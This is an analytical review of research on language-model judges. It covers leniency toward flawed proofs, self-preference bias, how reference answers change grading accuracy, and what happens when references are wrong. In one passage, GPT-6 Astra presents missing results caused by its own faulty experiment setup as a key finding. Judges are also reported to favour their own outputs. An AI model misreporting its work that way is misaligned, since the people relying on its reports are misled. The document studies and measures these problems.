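Changing the grading instructions made little difference. A plain pass-or-fail prompt produced the same leniency, so the scale did not cause it. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one, and Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely overrides a rubric's specific penalties. However, the experts graded only under the expert rubric. A judge that followed the stricter course-specific rubric perfectly should agree with them less, so the small change in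 correlation is weak evidence of whether the model followed the rubric.

### Polished writing

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges mistake the appearance of rigour for rigour. In their comments, the experts penalised broken chains of reasoning, missing assumptions and false premises, while the judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure. In one algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, models assumed that the graph was finite, which their induction needed in order to end. In a graph theory problem, they assumed the correspondence they were supposed to verify and ignored the condition that the graph be connected. A proof with such gaps still looks complete, so a reader has to ask what is missing to notice them.

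The statistical evidence is weaker. Grades from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose with the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof, but the correlations were only 0.169 and 0.157, so typesetting density accounted for less than 3% of the variation in each model's grades. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades showed no such correlation, so formatting cannot explain why it passed 38% of the flawed proofs.

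Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found a stronger link between judges' verdicts and the surface of the text. They studied judges on mathematical reasoning problems with checkable answers. They predicted 70–75% of the judgments correctly from simple features such as part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), without checking the mathematics. This doesn't show that the judges looked only at the surface, because wrong solutions may read differently from correct ones, in which case even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable.

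### Stronger candidates

Stephan and colleagues also found that judges tended to favour the better model's responses even when its answer was wrong. The judges consistently identified which model was better on average but largely failed to improve results on the task.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. One model is right on 80% of problems and another on 60%, independently of each other, and a judge always prefers the stronger model's response. Only the stronger model is right on 32% of problems, and only the weaker on 12%. When exactly one model is right, the judge therefore picks the correct response 73% of the time (32/44), and it ranks the models correctly. But the answers it selects are right 80% of the time, the same as the stronger model's answers without a judge.

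A judge can pass more of the stronger models' wrong responses without knowing who wrote them, so this need not be deference. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of catching each error and passes a response when it catches none. It will pass 40% of the responses that contain one error but only 0.4³, or about 6%, of those that contain three. If strong models' wrong responses tend to contain fewer errors, they will pass more often, even if the judge treats every error alike. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges caught a smaller share of stronger candidates' wrong responses.

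When a judge is more lenient towards stronger candidates, it usually exaggerates a real lead and leaves the ranking unchanged. The danger is greater when a model writes well but is weak in the subject being tested. In *QEDBench*, experts accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs for every problem in differential equations but for only 15.8% of those in graph theory. A judge influenced by how competent the writing seems overall could badly overrate the model's graph theory proofs.

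### Missing knowledge

A judge cannot catch an error if it doesn't know that it is one. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, July 2026) tested how much judges knew about their task, and then how their verdicts changed when the prompt included a reference answer. Across three languages, judges without a reference gave too much credit to incorrect answers. In the most extreme case, adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts. Where human annotations were available, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to them.

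A reference answer gives the judge both knowledge and something to match. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. An unaided judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645, which rose to 0.852 when its prompt included the relevant knowledge but no reference answer. Adding the knowledge therefore closed more than half of the gap between the unaided judge and a perfect one.

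A judge's ignorance can make it too harsh or too lenient, depending on how it grades, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why the errors favour the candidate. A judge that compares a response with its own answer, as many of Zhou and colleagues' judges did, tends to fail the response when its own answer is wrong. A judge that looks for faults and passes a response if it finds none tends to be too lenient, because it recognises fewer faults.

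A judge tends to grade a long analytical answer by looking for faults rather than by comparing it with the judge's own attempt, because sound answers can differ so much that a mismatch is weak evidence of an error. This probably explains much of why judges are strict on short-answer problems and lenient on proofs, although no experiment here has compared the two ways of grading on the same questions.

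### Self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses, would be especially harmful to rankings because by definition it favours one candidate. The early study *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* had three models score summaries from 1 to 5, and compared each model's scores for its own work with its scores for others' by calculating each score's share of the two scores' total. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3 and Claude 2's summary 2, Claude 2's share was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. The study also found that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries much better than the two weaker models recognised theirs.

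However, a share of 0.4 may be fair. If GPT-4's summary really was better, any good judge should have preferred it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by comparing responses of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

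Each model then chose between its own response and an equally good one from another model. Its self-preference is how often it chose its own response, minus a baseline from comparisons that exclude its responses. If a model chose itself 60% of the time against a baseline of 50%, its self-preference would be 10 percentage points. The researchers measured this only for models that could pick the better response in at least 80% of clearly unequal pairs, because a model that chose at random would appear to have no self-preference.

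More capable models were not reliably fairer judges of their own work. Several state-of-the-art models separated good responses from bad ones very well but still favoured their own, some of them strongly. Having the judge score separate qualities before reaching a verdict reduced this self-preference by 31.5% on average.

The pairs were less equal than the method implies. The two outside judges' scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the cut-off for equality. Three human experts who sorted cases chosen to be hard agreed with the method's labels 79.8% of the time. Most of these errors should add noise rather than bias. But if a model's response was better in a way both outside judges missed, the model was correct to prefer it, and that preference still counted against the model. Some questions were also very ordinary, such as one asking for an easy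 way to clean a showerhead, for which both "equal" responses recommend a bag of vinegar.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the data used in a model's later training both affect self-preference. A judge may therefore favour a familiar style, which related models would share, rather than its own text specifically. The paper measured self-preference against the verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3), so any bias they shared could distort the measurement.

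Self-preference has almost no effect on how judges score proofs. After adjusting for the experts' scores and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges changed the scores of models from their own family by between −0.014 and +0.033. These judges inflated scores by 0.18 to 0.36, so self-preference cannot be the main reason they passed flawed proofs.

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found judges more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family. This could happen without favouritism if a judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. The judges in *QEDBench* had a rubric for every problem, which may have reduced both effects. Consistent with this, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers.

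A model may also overrate its own work because it misses the flaws in it, and even the best models produce flawed work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

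*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget too small for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. GPT-6 Astra wasn't acting as a judge here, but a model that fails to detect a flaw in its own experiment is unlikely to mark another model down for the same flaw.

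### When judges are too strict

Some judges instead tend to fail right answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes with those of two human raters, who had an official answer to each question. The raters accepted 72% of the answers and the judge 62.1%. The judge failed 15% of the answers that the raters accepted but passed only about 3% of those they rejected. It tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. An incomplete reference answer can also cause this kind of strictness.

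In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), a judge scored each translated conversation against a checklist of what it should have achieved. The scores were 11.8 to 18.8 points below estimates based on human ratings in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, but only 1.7 points below in Arabic. Those estimates extend ratings of a sample to conversations that nobody read. Still, the result shows that a checklist doesn't always make a judge lenient, even though it did in Zhu's experiment.

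Judges can also be strict about mathematics that they understand. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 below the experts on average, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the judges taking points off for unstated steps in standard contour integrals, which experts accept by convention. In Kong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake when it rejected valid proofs for customary omissions.

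Part of the difference between disciplines may be simple arithmetic. A judge can be too lenient only with wrong responses and too strict only with correct ones, so the direction of its overall error depends on how many of each it sees. It overstates a candidate's pass rate when the wrong responses it passes outnumber the correct ones it fails, that is, when (1 − a)f > ar, or

a < f / (f + r)

For DeepSeek-V3's overall rates in *QEDBench*, the threshold is 0.396 / (0.396 + 0.123), or about 76%. If 95% of the proofs in a set were valid, a judge with these rates would pass about 85%, ten points too few. If 40% were valid, it would pass about 59%, nearly 19 points too many. The candidates did very well in complex analysis, where the judges looked strict, and much worse in combinatorics, where the judges looked most lenient. The judges' error rates probably varied between disciplines too, but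 some of this pattern would appear even if they were the same in every discipline.

A judge can overestimate accuracy even if it fails correct answers at a higher rate than it passes wrong ones. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), six systems answered 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, and only 20.4% of their answers were correct. With the reference answer in its prompt, Qwen3-14B, a small model from April 2025, failed 16.6% of the correct answers and passed 10.3% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were about four times as common, its verdicts implied an accuracy of 25.2%. Without the reference, neither it nor an 8-billion-parameter judge could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones. Evaluators face the same imbalance whenever they use questions that most candidates get wrong, and even a modest false acceptance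 rate then makes the candidates look better than they are.

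## How a reference answer changes the judge's task

A reference answer changes the judge's task from deciding whether a response is right to deciding whether it agrees with an answer already known to be right. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem to do this, so its own ability to solve it should matter much less.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) define the two grading tasks formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question, R the response and a the reference answer. Without a reference, the judge must decide whether R belongs to A, while with one it must decide whether R is equivalent to a. If every correct answer is a rewording of a, both tests give the same result, and the second is usually easier. If A also contains answers that differ from a, a correct response may not match the reference.

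Matching a response to a reference answer can also be harder than checking the response directly. Suppose a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a closed loop. A judge can check a response by tracing a loop in it. To compare the response with a reference network, the judge would have to work out whether the two are the same apart from how their points are labelled. That takes more effort, and a mismatch wouldn't show that the response was wrong, since a different network could also be correct.

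### The telephone lease

One question in BFF-Bench, the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark, shows how much work a reference can save a judge. On 1 April 2023, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for the year to 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

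Suppose a response reports an expense of $3,000, the cash that Abigail paid in 2023. To see that this is wrong, a judge with no reference has to know that IFRS 16 permits a simpler treatment for low-value assets and that telephones qualify. It also has to know that this treatment spreads the total cost over the lease, whenever the payments fall due. Then it has to do the arithmetic:

total payments = 3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000 = 21,000

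expense per year = 21,000 / 2 = 10,500

expense for April to December = 10,500 × 9/12 = 7,875

A judge that fails to apply the rule about spreading the cost may accept $3,000, which is a real figure from the question and easy to defend in fluent prose. If the four steps are independent, even a judge that gets each one right 90% of the time reaches $7,875 only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A judge with the reference can immediately detect that $3,000 doesn't match $7,875.

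Comparing a response with the reference can still take some thought. A response might say that the lease costs $875 a month from April, which the judge must multiply by nine to match the reference. Another might give the correct total of $7,875 but treat the $4,875 that Abigail still owes as money paid in advance. The judge would miss that error if it checked only the total.

Measures of textual similarity are poor at using a reference to judge responses. The researchers who built BFF-Bench used them to pick whichever of two responses more closely resembled an expert's reference. The choices agreed with the expert grades at a kappa of only 0.15 for BLEU and 0.26 for ROUGE. The best of five embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning, reached 0.35. Language models with the same references did far better, so a reference is most useful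 to a judge that can understand both the reference and the response.

### Grading with and without an expert's answer

BFF-Bench contains 160 questions in 80 two-turn conversations. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote the questions and reference answers. Other analysts from the group checked each answer, and any correction went through the same check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after correcting their reference answers. They collected 1,200 model responses to the 200 questions and had three people grade each response for correctness.

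Five models from 2024 served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 7B and Yi-1.5 34B. Each judge also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human grades in pairwise grading, where the judge picked the more correct of two responses.

| Judge | Answered: no reference | Answered: own | Answered: human | Failed: no reference | Failed: own | Failed: human |
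|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had failed, a human reference raised its kappa as a judge from 0.30 to 0.83. If chance agreement is one half, it went from picking the better response 65% of the time to about 92%. On questions it had answered correctly, its kappa rose only from 0.78 to 0.92. The human reference closed most of the gap between the two sets of questions, as we would expect if it saved the judge from having to solve them.

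The researchers changed only the reference, so general ability and question difficulty can't explain the improvement. Similarly, *Reference-Guided Verdict* had reported in 2024 that models given the correct answer accurately graded responses to questions they had themselves failed.

Given their own answers, all five judges graded better on questions they had answered correctly, but none improved on questions they had failed. GPT-4o's kappa on the failed questions fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Asking a judge to solve the problem before grading is a common and easy precaution, but on this evidence it improves grading only where the judge was already fairly good. It doesn't help where the judge is weakest, and can make its grading there worse.

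Single grading showed a similar pattern with more noise. On questions GPT-4o had failed, its kappa with the graders was 0.16 with no reference, 0.13 with its own and 0.81 with a human one. On questions it had answered correctly, the figures were 0.46, 0.52 and 0.59. With a human reference, kappa was lower on the questions it had answered correctly, probably because more of the responses to those questions were correct, which reduces kappa. Its F1 scores with a human reference were almost equal, at 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.84 on those it had failed.

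### Wrong references and irrelevant ones

The researchers also gave the judges a set of wrong references, which addressed the question but contained mistakes, and a set of random references, which had nothing to do with the question. One of the wrong references swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account (an American savings plan).

Wrong references made judges mark many correct responses as incorrect, and a subtly wrong reference could be worse than none. Random references didn't have this effect, presumably because a judge can recognize that an answer about something else is irrelevant and rely on its own knowledge instead.

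The simplified judge that passes a response only when two answers match shows why a wrong reference is so harmful. This time it compares the response with the reference, and when the reference is wrong, 20% of wrong responses contain the same error.

| What the judge compares the response with | Correct responses passed | Wrong responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| A correct reference | 100% | 0% |
| Its own answer, right 90% of the time | 90% | 2% |
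| A wrong reference | 0% | 20% |

A judge given a wrong reference accepts only wrong responses. A judge with no reference should do better, because even if it doesn't know the answer, it can still detect a contradiction or a bad step. This explains why GPT-4o graded worse with its own wrong answers as references than with no reference.

In practice, judges don't follow references so strictly. Many passed some responses that disagreed with a wrong reference, mostly because they mistakenly judged that the two matched. GPT-4o sometimes detected the error in the reference and disregarded it, as with the definitions of the two savings products.

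### References written by models

Since correctness matters so much, a human may not need to write the reference. In a test on BFF-Bench, the judges received GPT-4o answers that humans had marked correct, and they came close to the agreement they reached with human-written references. Most of the benefit of a human reference therefore came from its correctness, and little came from its style or authorship. An expert still has to check the model's answer, but checking can take less time than writing one.

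Skipping the check is risky. The references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions came from a model, and 15 of the 40 were faulty. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference starts from a correct formula:

area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

The triangle with these corners has area ½ |0 − 3 − 3| = 3. The reference answer has +3 where the first −3 should be, so it gives an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. A judge that followed it would mark every correct answer wrong.

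Even so, unchecked references can help if their author is much better at the task than the judge. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open judges from 2024 with references by GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of them. The judges chose the better of two responses, on five datasets where people had mostly judged how well responses followed instructions. With an ordinary prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human choice 72.3% of the time. References the judges wrote themselves raised this to 73.3%, and GPT-4o's references, used in the same way, raised it to 74.0%.

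The gain was much larger when the prompt explained how to use the reference. Shi and colleagues told the judges to check facts against it and to consider how closely each response matched it, which brought accuracy to 79.1%. Part of the gain came from a better prompt, which reached 73.7% without a reference, so the reference and the instructions for using it added about 5 points. The judgments tested were mostly preferences about ordinary requests, though, and an unchecked reference is more likely to be wrong on a hard analytical question.

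### Small judges with references

If matching an answer to a reference is easier than solving the problem, a small model with a reference might grade better than a large one without. On BFF-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 in single grading with human references. GPT-4o, a far stronger model, reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own. In pairwise grading, Qwen2.5 7B with human references had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o without a reference and 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own.

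Chandak and colleagues found a larger difference on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The judges graded responses by Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers measured agreement with Scott's π, a close relative of kappa. DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from December 2024, scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, released in April 2025, scored 0.97 with the reference answers.

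In the same study, people graded 800 free-form responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Judges given reference answers, including some small models, agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged without references, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. Other judges show the same leniency on proofs.

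When a judge has a reference answer, its remaining errors tend to be strict rather than lenient. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references produced 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

Chandak and colleagues found that older small models matched answers to references poorly, and they date the improvement to recent generations. Now that small models can do this, grading with references is economical, because each reference has to be written and checked only once and then serves for every candidate that answers the question. BFF-Bench used 200 references for 1,200 responses, or six each, and a public benchmark may use the same reference for hundreds of models.

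### Self-preference

BFF-Bench's judges on average accepted a larger share of their own wrong responses than of other models', with any reference or none. The gap was widest when a judge had no reference or one it had written itself. Human references narrowed the gap and lowered both error rates overall.

Shared mistakes could again be the cause, because a response and a reference by the same model are likely to contain the same error. In the simplified judge, the share of wrong responses that match a wrong reference would then rise from 20% towards 100%. A reference from somebody else removes this reason for the errors to match. The BFF-Bench paper warns that using a model's answers as references for that model may increase its self-preference, even when people have checked the answers.

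### How far the BFF-Bench result extends

The result covers questions that a reference answer can settle. The analysts kept difficult questions that were unambiguous and self-contained, and the researchers left ambiguous cases out of the analysis. Chandak and colleagues had to be even more selective, keeping only questions specific enough to have a single correct answer. This removed more than half of their multiple-choice questions and shifted the rest towards science and mathematics. A legal opinion or an investment case would rarely pass such a filter. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme helped only slightly on olympiad proofs, where a valid solution can take a different route from the reference.

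The human graders also had the reference and were instructed to grade as if it were correct, even if they found a mistake in it. A judge with the same reference will therefore agree with them partly because both are following it. Some of the improvement in agreement would appear even if the reference were wrong.

Another BFF-Bench question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of one class of a structured security. The class is worth $183.16 million and the underlying assets $550.75 million, and the sponsor has to retain 5% of the loan, or $20.35 million. The expert's reference subtracts the retained amount from the value of the assets and gets 34.53%. A judge that divides by the full value gets 33.26% and would fail a response that agrees with the expert. The question doesn't specify this subtraction, so the reference gives the judge the graders' convention as well as financial knowledge. That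 is useful if the convention is right, but it doesn't show that the judge has become better at recognising good analysis.

The main finding probably holds despite these cautions, because the analysts had checked the references and questions like the telephone lease are unlikely to allow a second convention. But the cautions do suggest that the kappa of 0.83 overstates how well GPT-4o would agree with an expert who graded independently.

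### Judges from 2026

The BFF-Bench experiment first appeared in 2025, and its April 2026 revision still uses judge models from 2024. Current models can answer many more questions, so they should need references less often, but they still badly need them for questions they can't answer themselves.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* compares how language models grade answers with and without the correct figure. The questions concern figures for perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, and the researchers calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and two small Qwen3 models from 2025 each graded the same 4,530 answers both ways.

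| Judge | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Wrong answers passed, with / without | Correct answers failed, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 | 0.1% / 11.1% | 2.3% / 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 | 10.3% / 45.7% | 16.6% / 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 | 17.0% / 58.0% | 7.3% / 22.4% |

Both small judges with the reference had a higher kappa than Claude Opus 5.5 without it, so the BFF-Bench result about small judges holds here with a much stronger model judging without a reference. But a better judge also made much better use of the reference.

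The reference also changed how the judges ranked the candidates. The answers came from six systems that used the same language model but gave it different ways to look things up. With the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked all six in the correct order. Without the reference, Qwen3-14B ranked first the system that did no lookup, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct. Qwen3-14B had accepted 67.9% of the wrong ones.

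The best system, which could query the database of device records directly, was right 52.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge, passed 46.6% of the system's wrong answers. A figure from a database query looks equally precise whether or not the query was right. When the judge could see the query and its results, it caught some of the errors, such as an average where the question asked for a median, and passed 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the reference answer, it passed 0.8%.

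This is an extreme case, because nobody could work out the median of hundreds of devices from the question alone. The correct labels also came from fixed numerical rules, and the judges with a reference saw those rules, so a near-perfect kappa mostly shows that Claude Opus 5.5 can apply a rule. An expert grading a financial argument would have to make choices that weren't needed to assign these labels.

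### Facts and conclusions

A reference gives the judge facts it may not know and the conclusion that follows from them. Source documents, which would spare an evaluator from writing a reference answer, barely helped Claude Opus 5.5 in the solar cell experiment. With up to eight relevant passages from the literature in its prompt, its kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576. A judge can't work out the median of a much larger set of papers from eight passages.

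Sources help a judge more when they contain the information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge's balanced accuracy on single-answer questions was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.852 with only the relevant knowledge. The knowledge alone provided most of the reference answer's benefit.

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found cases where most of a reference answer's effect came from stating the conclusion. Their judges checked the values an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool. In one example, a user asks for a picture of a man in a red dress without mentioning image quality. The tool's documentation gives "high" as the default, so "high" is the correct value. Although the judges could read the documentation, they were less willing to accept correct defaults than values the user had stated.

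The researchers first tried repeating the default and listing any related words in the user's request. On 142 correct defaults, this changed the judges' acceptance rates by at most about 6 percentage points. They then had a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, write a reference that gave the expected value and explained why the default applied. Acceptance rose to between 73% and 88%. The test somewhat favours the method, because the researchers chose cases in which the reference had reached the right conclusion, but it shows that a judge can have all the facts in its prompt and still fail to draw the conclusion.

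The model that wrote these references read the whole conversation, of which the judges saw only part, and never saw the agent's proposed value. In both respects, it differed from a judge that writes its own reference from the same prompt and then repeats its own mistake. In a second test, the researchers removed the correct value from the judges' prompt and left a wrong one visible. The chance that a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one fell to between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. With the separate model's reference, the chance rose to at least 98%.

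The judges tended to follow a stated value, which also made most of them easy to mislead. When the researchers added extracts containing the wrong value under review, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values. The fourth and largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two. None of the judges was a frontier model, and a stronger model might accept fewer.

Researchers have done less testing of this kind on long analytical answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three judges, including GPT-5.4 Pro, graded Thai bar exam essays. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when the researchers withheld the reference answer. The reference made the judges grade more alike, but that may be because they were all following the same document, so the drop doesn't show how much accuracy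 they lost without it.

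## When the reference is wrong or one answer among many

References improved grading on BFF-Bench because analysts had checked them and because each question had one right answer. Without those conditions, a response can be right and still disagree with the reference. The reference may be false or incomplete, or it may be only one of several good answers.

### How each fault changes the grades

A false reference can make a judge fail correct responses and pass incorrect ones. Suppose the legislature has extended the time limit for suing over a defective machine from three years to six for all buyers. A buyer sues in the fifth year, and a reference written before the change concludes that the claim is too late. The judge then fails a response that cites the new provision and correctly concludes that the claim can go ahead, but passes one that applies the repealed rule. This can easily happen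 in fields where the rules change often. Korea split its National Fire Safety Code into two new codes in 2022, and according to *Beyond Case Law*, commercial search engines often still rank pages on the old code highest.

An incomplete reference mostly makes the judge too strict. Suppose a landlord returns a deposit late, and the reference concludes that the landlord owes interest. A response agrees but adds, correctly, that the landlord never registered the deposit, so the tenant can also claim a penalty. A judge may fail this response because the reference doesn't mention a penalty. The same reference can also make the judge too lenient, because a response that misses the penalty still matches it.

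When the reference is one of several acceptable answers, the judge tends to fail the others. Suppose a city wants less traffic in its centre, and the reference recommends charging cars to enter. A response instead recommends bus lanes and more expensive parking, using the city's own figures to argue that the charge would fall mainly on low-paid night workers who have no bus home. Both recommendations could be sound, but the judge fails the response because its conclusion differs from the reference. A judge that compares only conclusions will also pass a badly argued case for the charge.

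### References that contradict the judge's beliefs

These examples assume that the judge follows the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so when they believe the reference is false. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong one. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. They kept only replacements that all thirteen judges had identified as incorrect.

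Each judge then graded two responses to every question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed the replacement would pass the second response and fail the first. The table shows how often five of the judges gave the verdict that matched the replacement on SciQ, a set of science questions. With the original references, the same judges gave the expected verdict 91.7% to 99.4% of the time.

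| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The judges had particular trouble with responses that matched the replacement, which they often rejected. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so GPT-4o may have failed the matching response because it was false and the other because it didn't match the reference. Llama 3.3 70B must sometimes have ignored the reference, because its score is only possible if it passed more than a quarter of the responses that contradicted the replacement.

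The judges were able to follow the instructions. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the reference, its accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. The judges departed from the reference more often when the replacement answer named a famous person, and less often when the question was about a fast-changing fact, presumably because they had weaker beliefs about such facts.

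Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. That is true of size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. But the version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason did much better than the ordinary version, and GPT-5, which also reasons, lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason step by step increased its loss on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss, but only to 34.1 points.

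### Whether a judge should overrule a false reference

Lee and colleagues count it as a failure whenever a judge departs from the reference, because they think its job is to grade against whatever reference it receives. One reason to agree is that the evaluator may know something the judge doesn't, such as a fact that changed after its training. An evaluator who finds a mistake in a reference can also correct it and grade again. If the judge sometimes substitutes its own opinion without saying so, nobody can tell which grades to correct.

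The counterargument is that an evaluation should identify which responses are right. In this experiment, every verdict that agreed with the replacement was factually wrong. GPT-5 agreed with it 95.3% of the time, so only 4.7% of its verdicts were correct, compared with about half of GPT-4o's. A judge that follows the reference more closely will also repeat its mistakes more reliably.

Whether overruling helps depends on who is more likely to be wrong. Let e be the chance that the reference is wrong and j the chance that the judge's own answer is wrong, and suppose the two are independent. If the judge overrules the reference whenever they disagree, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one at a rate of (1 − e)j and a wrong answer with a right one at a rate of e(1 − j). The second rate is higher only when

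j < e

If 5% of references are wrong and the judge is wrong 20% of the time, then over 1,000 questions it wrongly overrules 190 good references and corrects 40 bad ones. A judge that is wrong only 2% of the time wrongly overrules 19 and corrects 49. Overruling can therefore improve grading when the judge knows more than the person who wrote the reference, but makes it worse when the judge knows less. On a hard question, an evaluator seldom knows which is the case.

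The safer approach is for the judge to grade against the reference and separately flag any reference it thinks is wrong. In the example with the weaker judge, an expert would have to recheck up to 240 of the 1,000 questions and would find between 40 and 50 faulty references. That is a lot of checking, but the judge's mistaken objections would no longer change any grades.

### When candidates know more than the author

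Failed responses can also help experts find faulty reference answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess and compared them with the specialists' own, rather than use a model judge, which they thought would add another source of error.

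GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case. No judge had misread anything, so better matching of answers to the original solutions would not have helped. The researchers also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and widened the answer key to accept those they had seen in the agents' answers.

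Errors in references matter more as candidates improve. Suppose 10% of references are wrong, independently of the candidate's mistakes, and no wrong response happens to match a wrong reference. A judge that matches perfectly would then give these results:

| | Candidate right 80% of the time | Candidate right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 72% | 88.2% |
| Failed although right | 8% | 9.8% |
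| Failed and wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Share of failures caused by the reference | 29% | 83% |

No candidate could score above 90% without repeating some of the author's errors, and most of the better candidate's apparent mistakes would be the author's. A candidate that made the same errors as the author would score higher than one that was always right.

Real benchmarks can have even more faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physics faculty and graduate researchers audit six benchmarks. They excluded 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam because the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Without them, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

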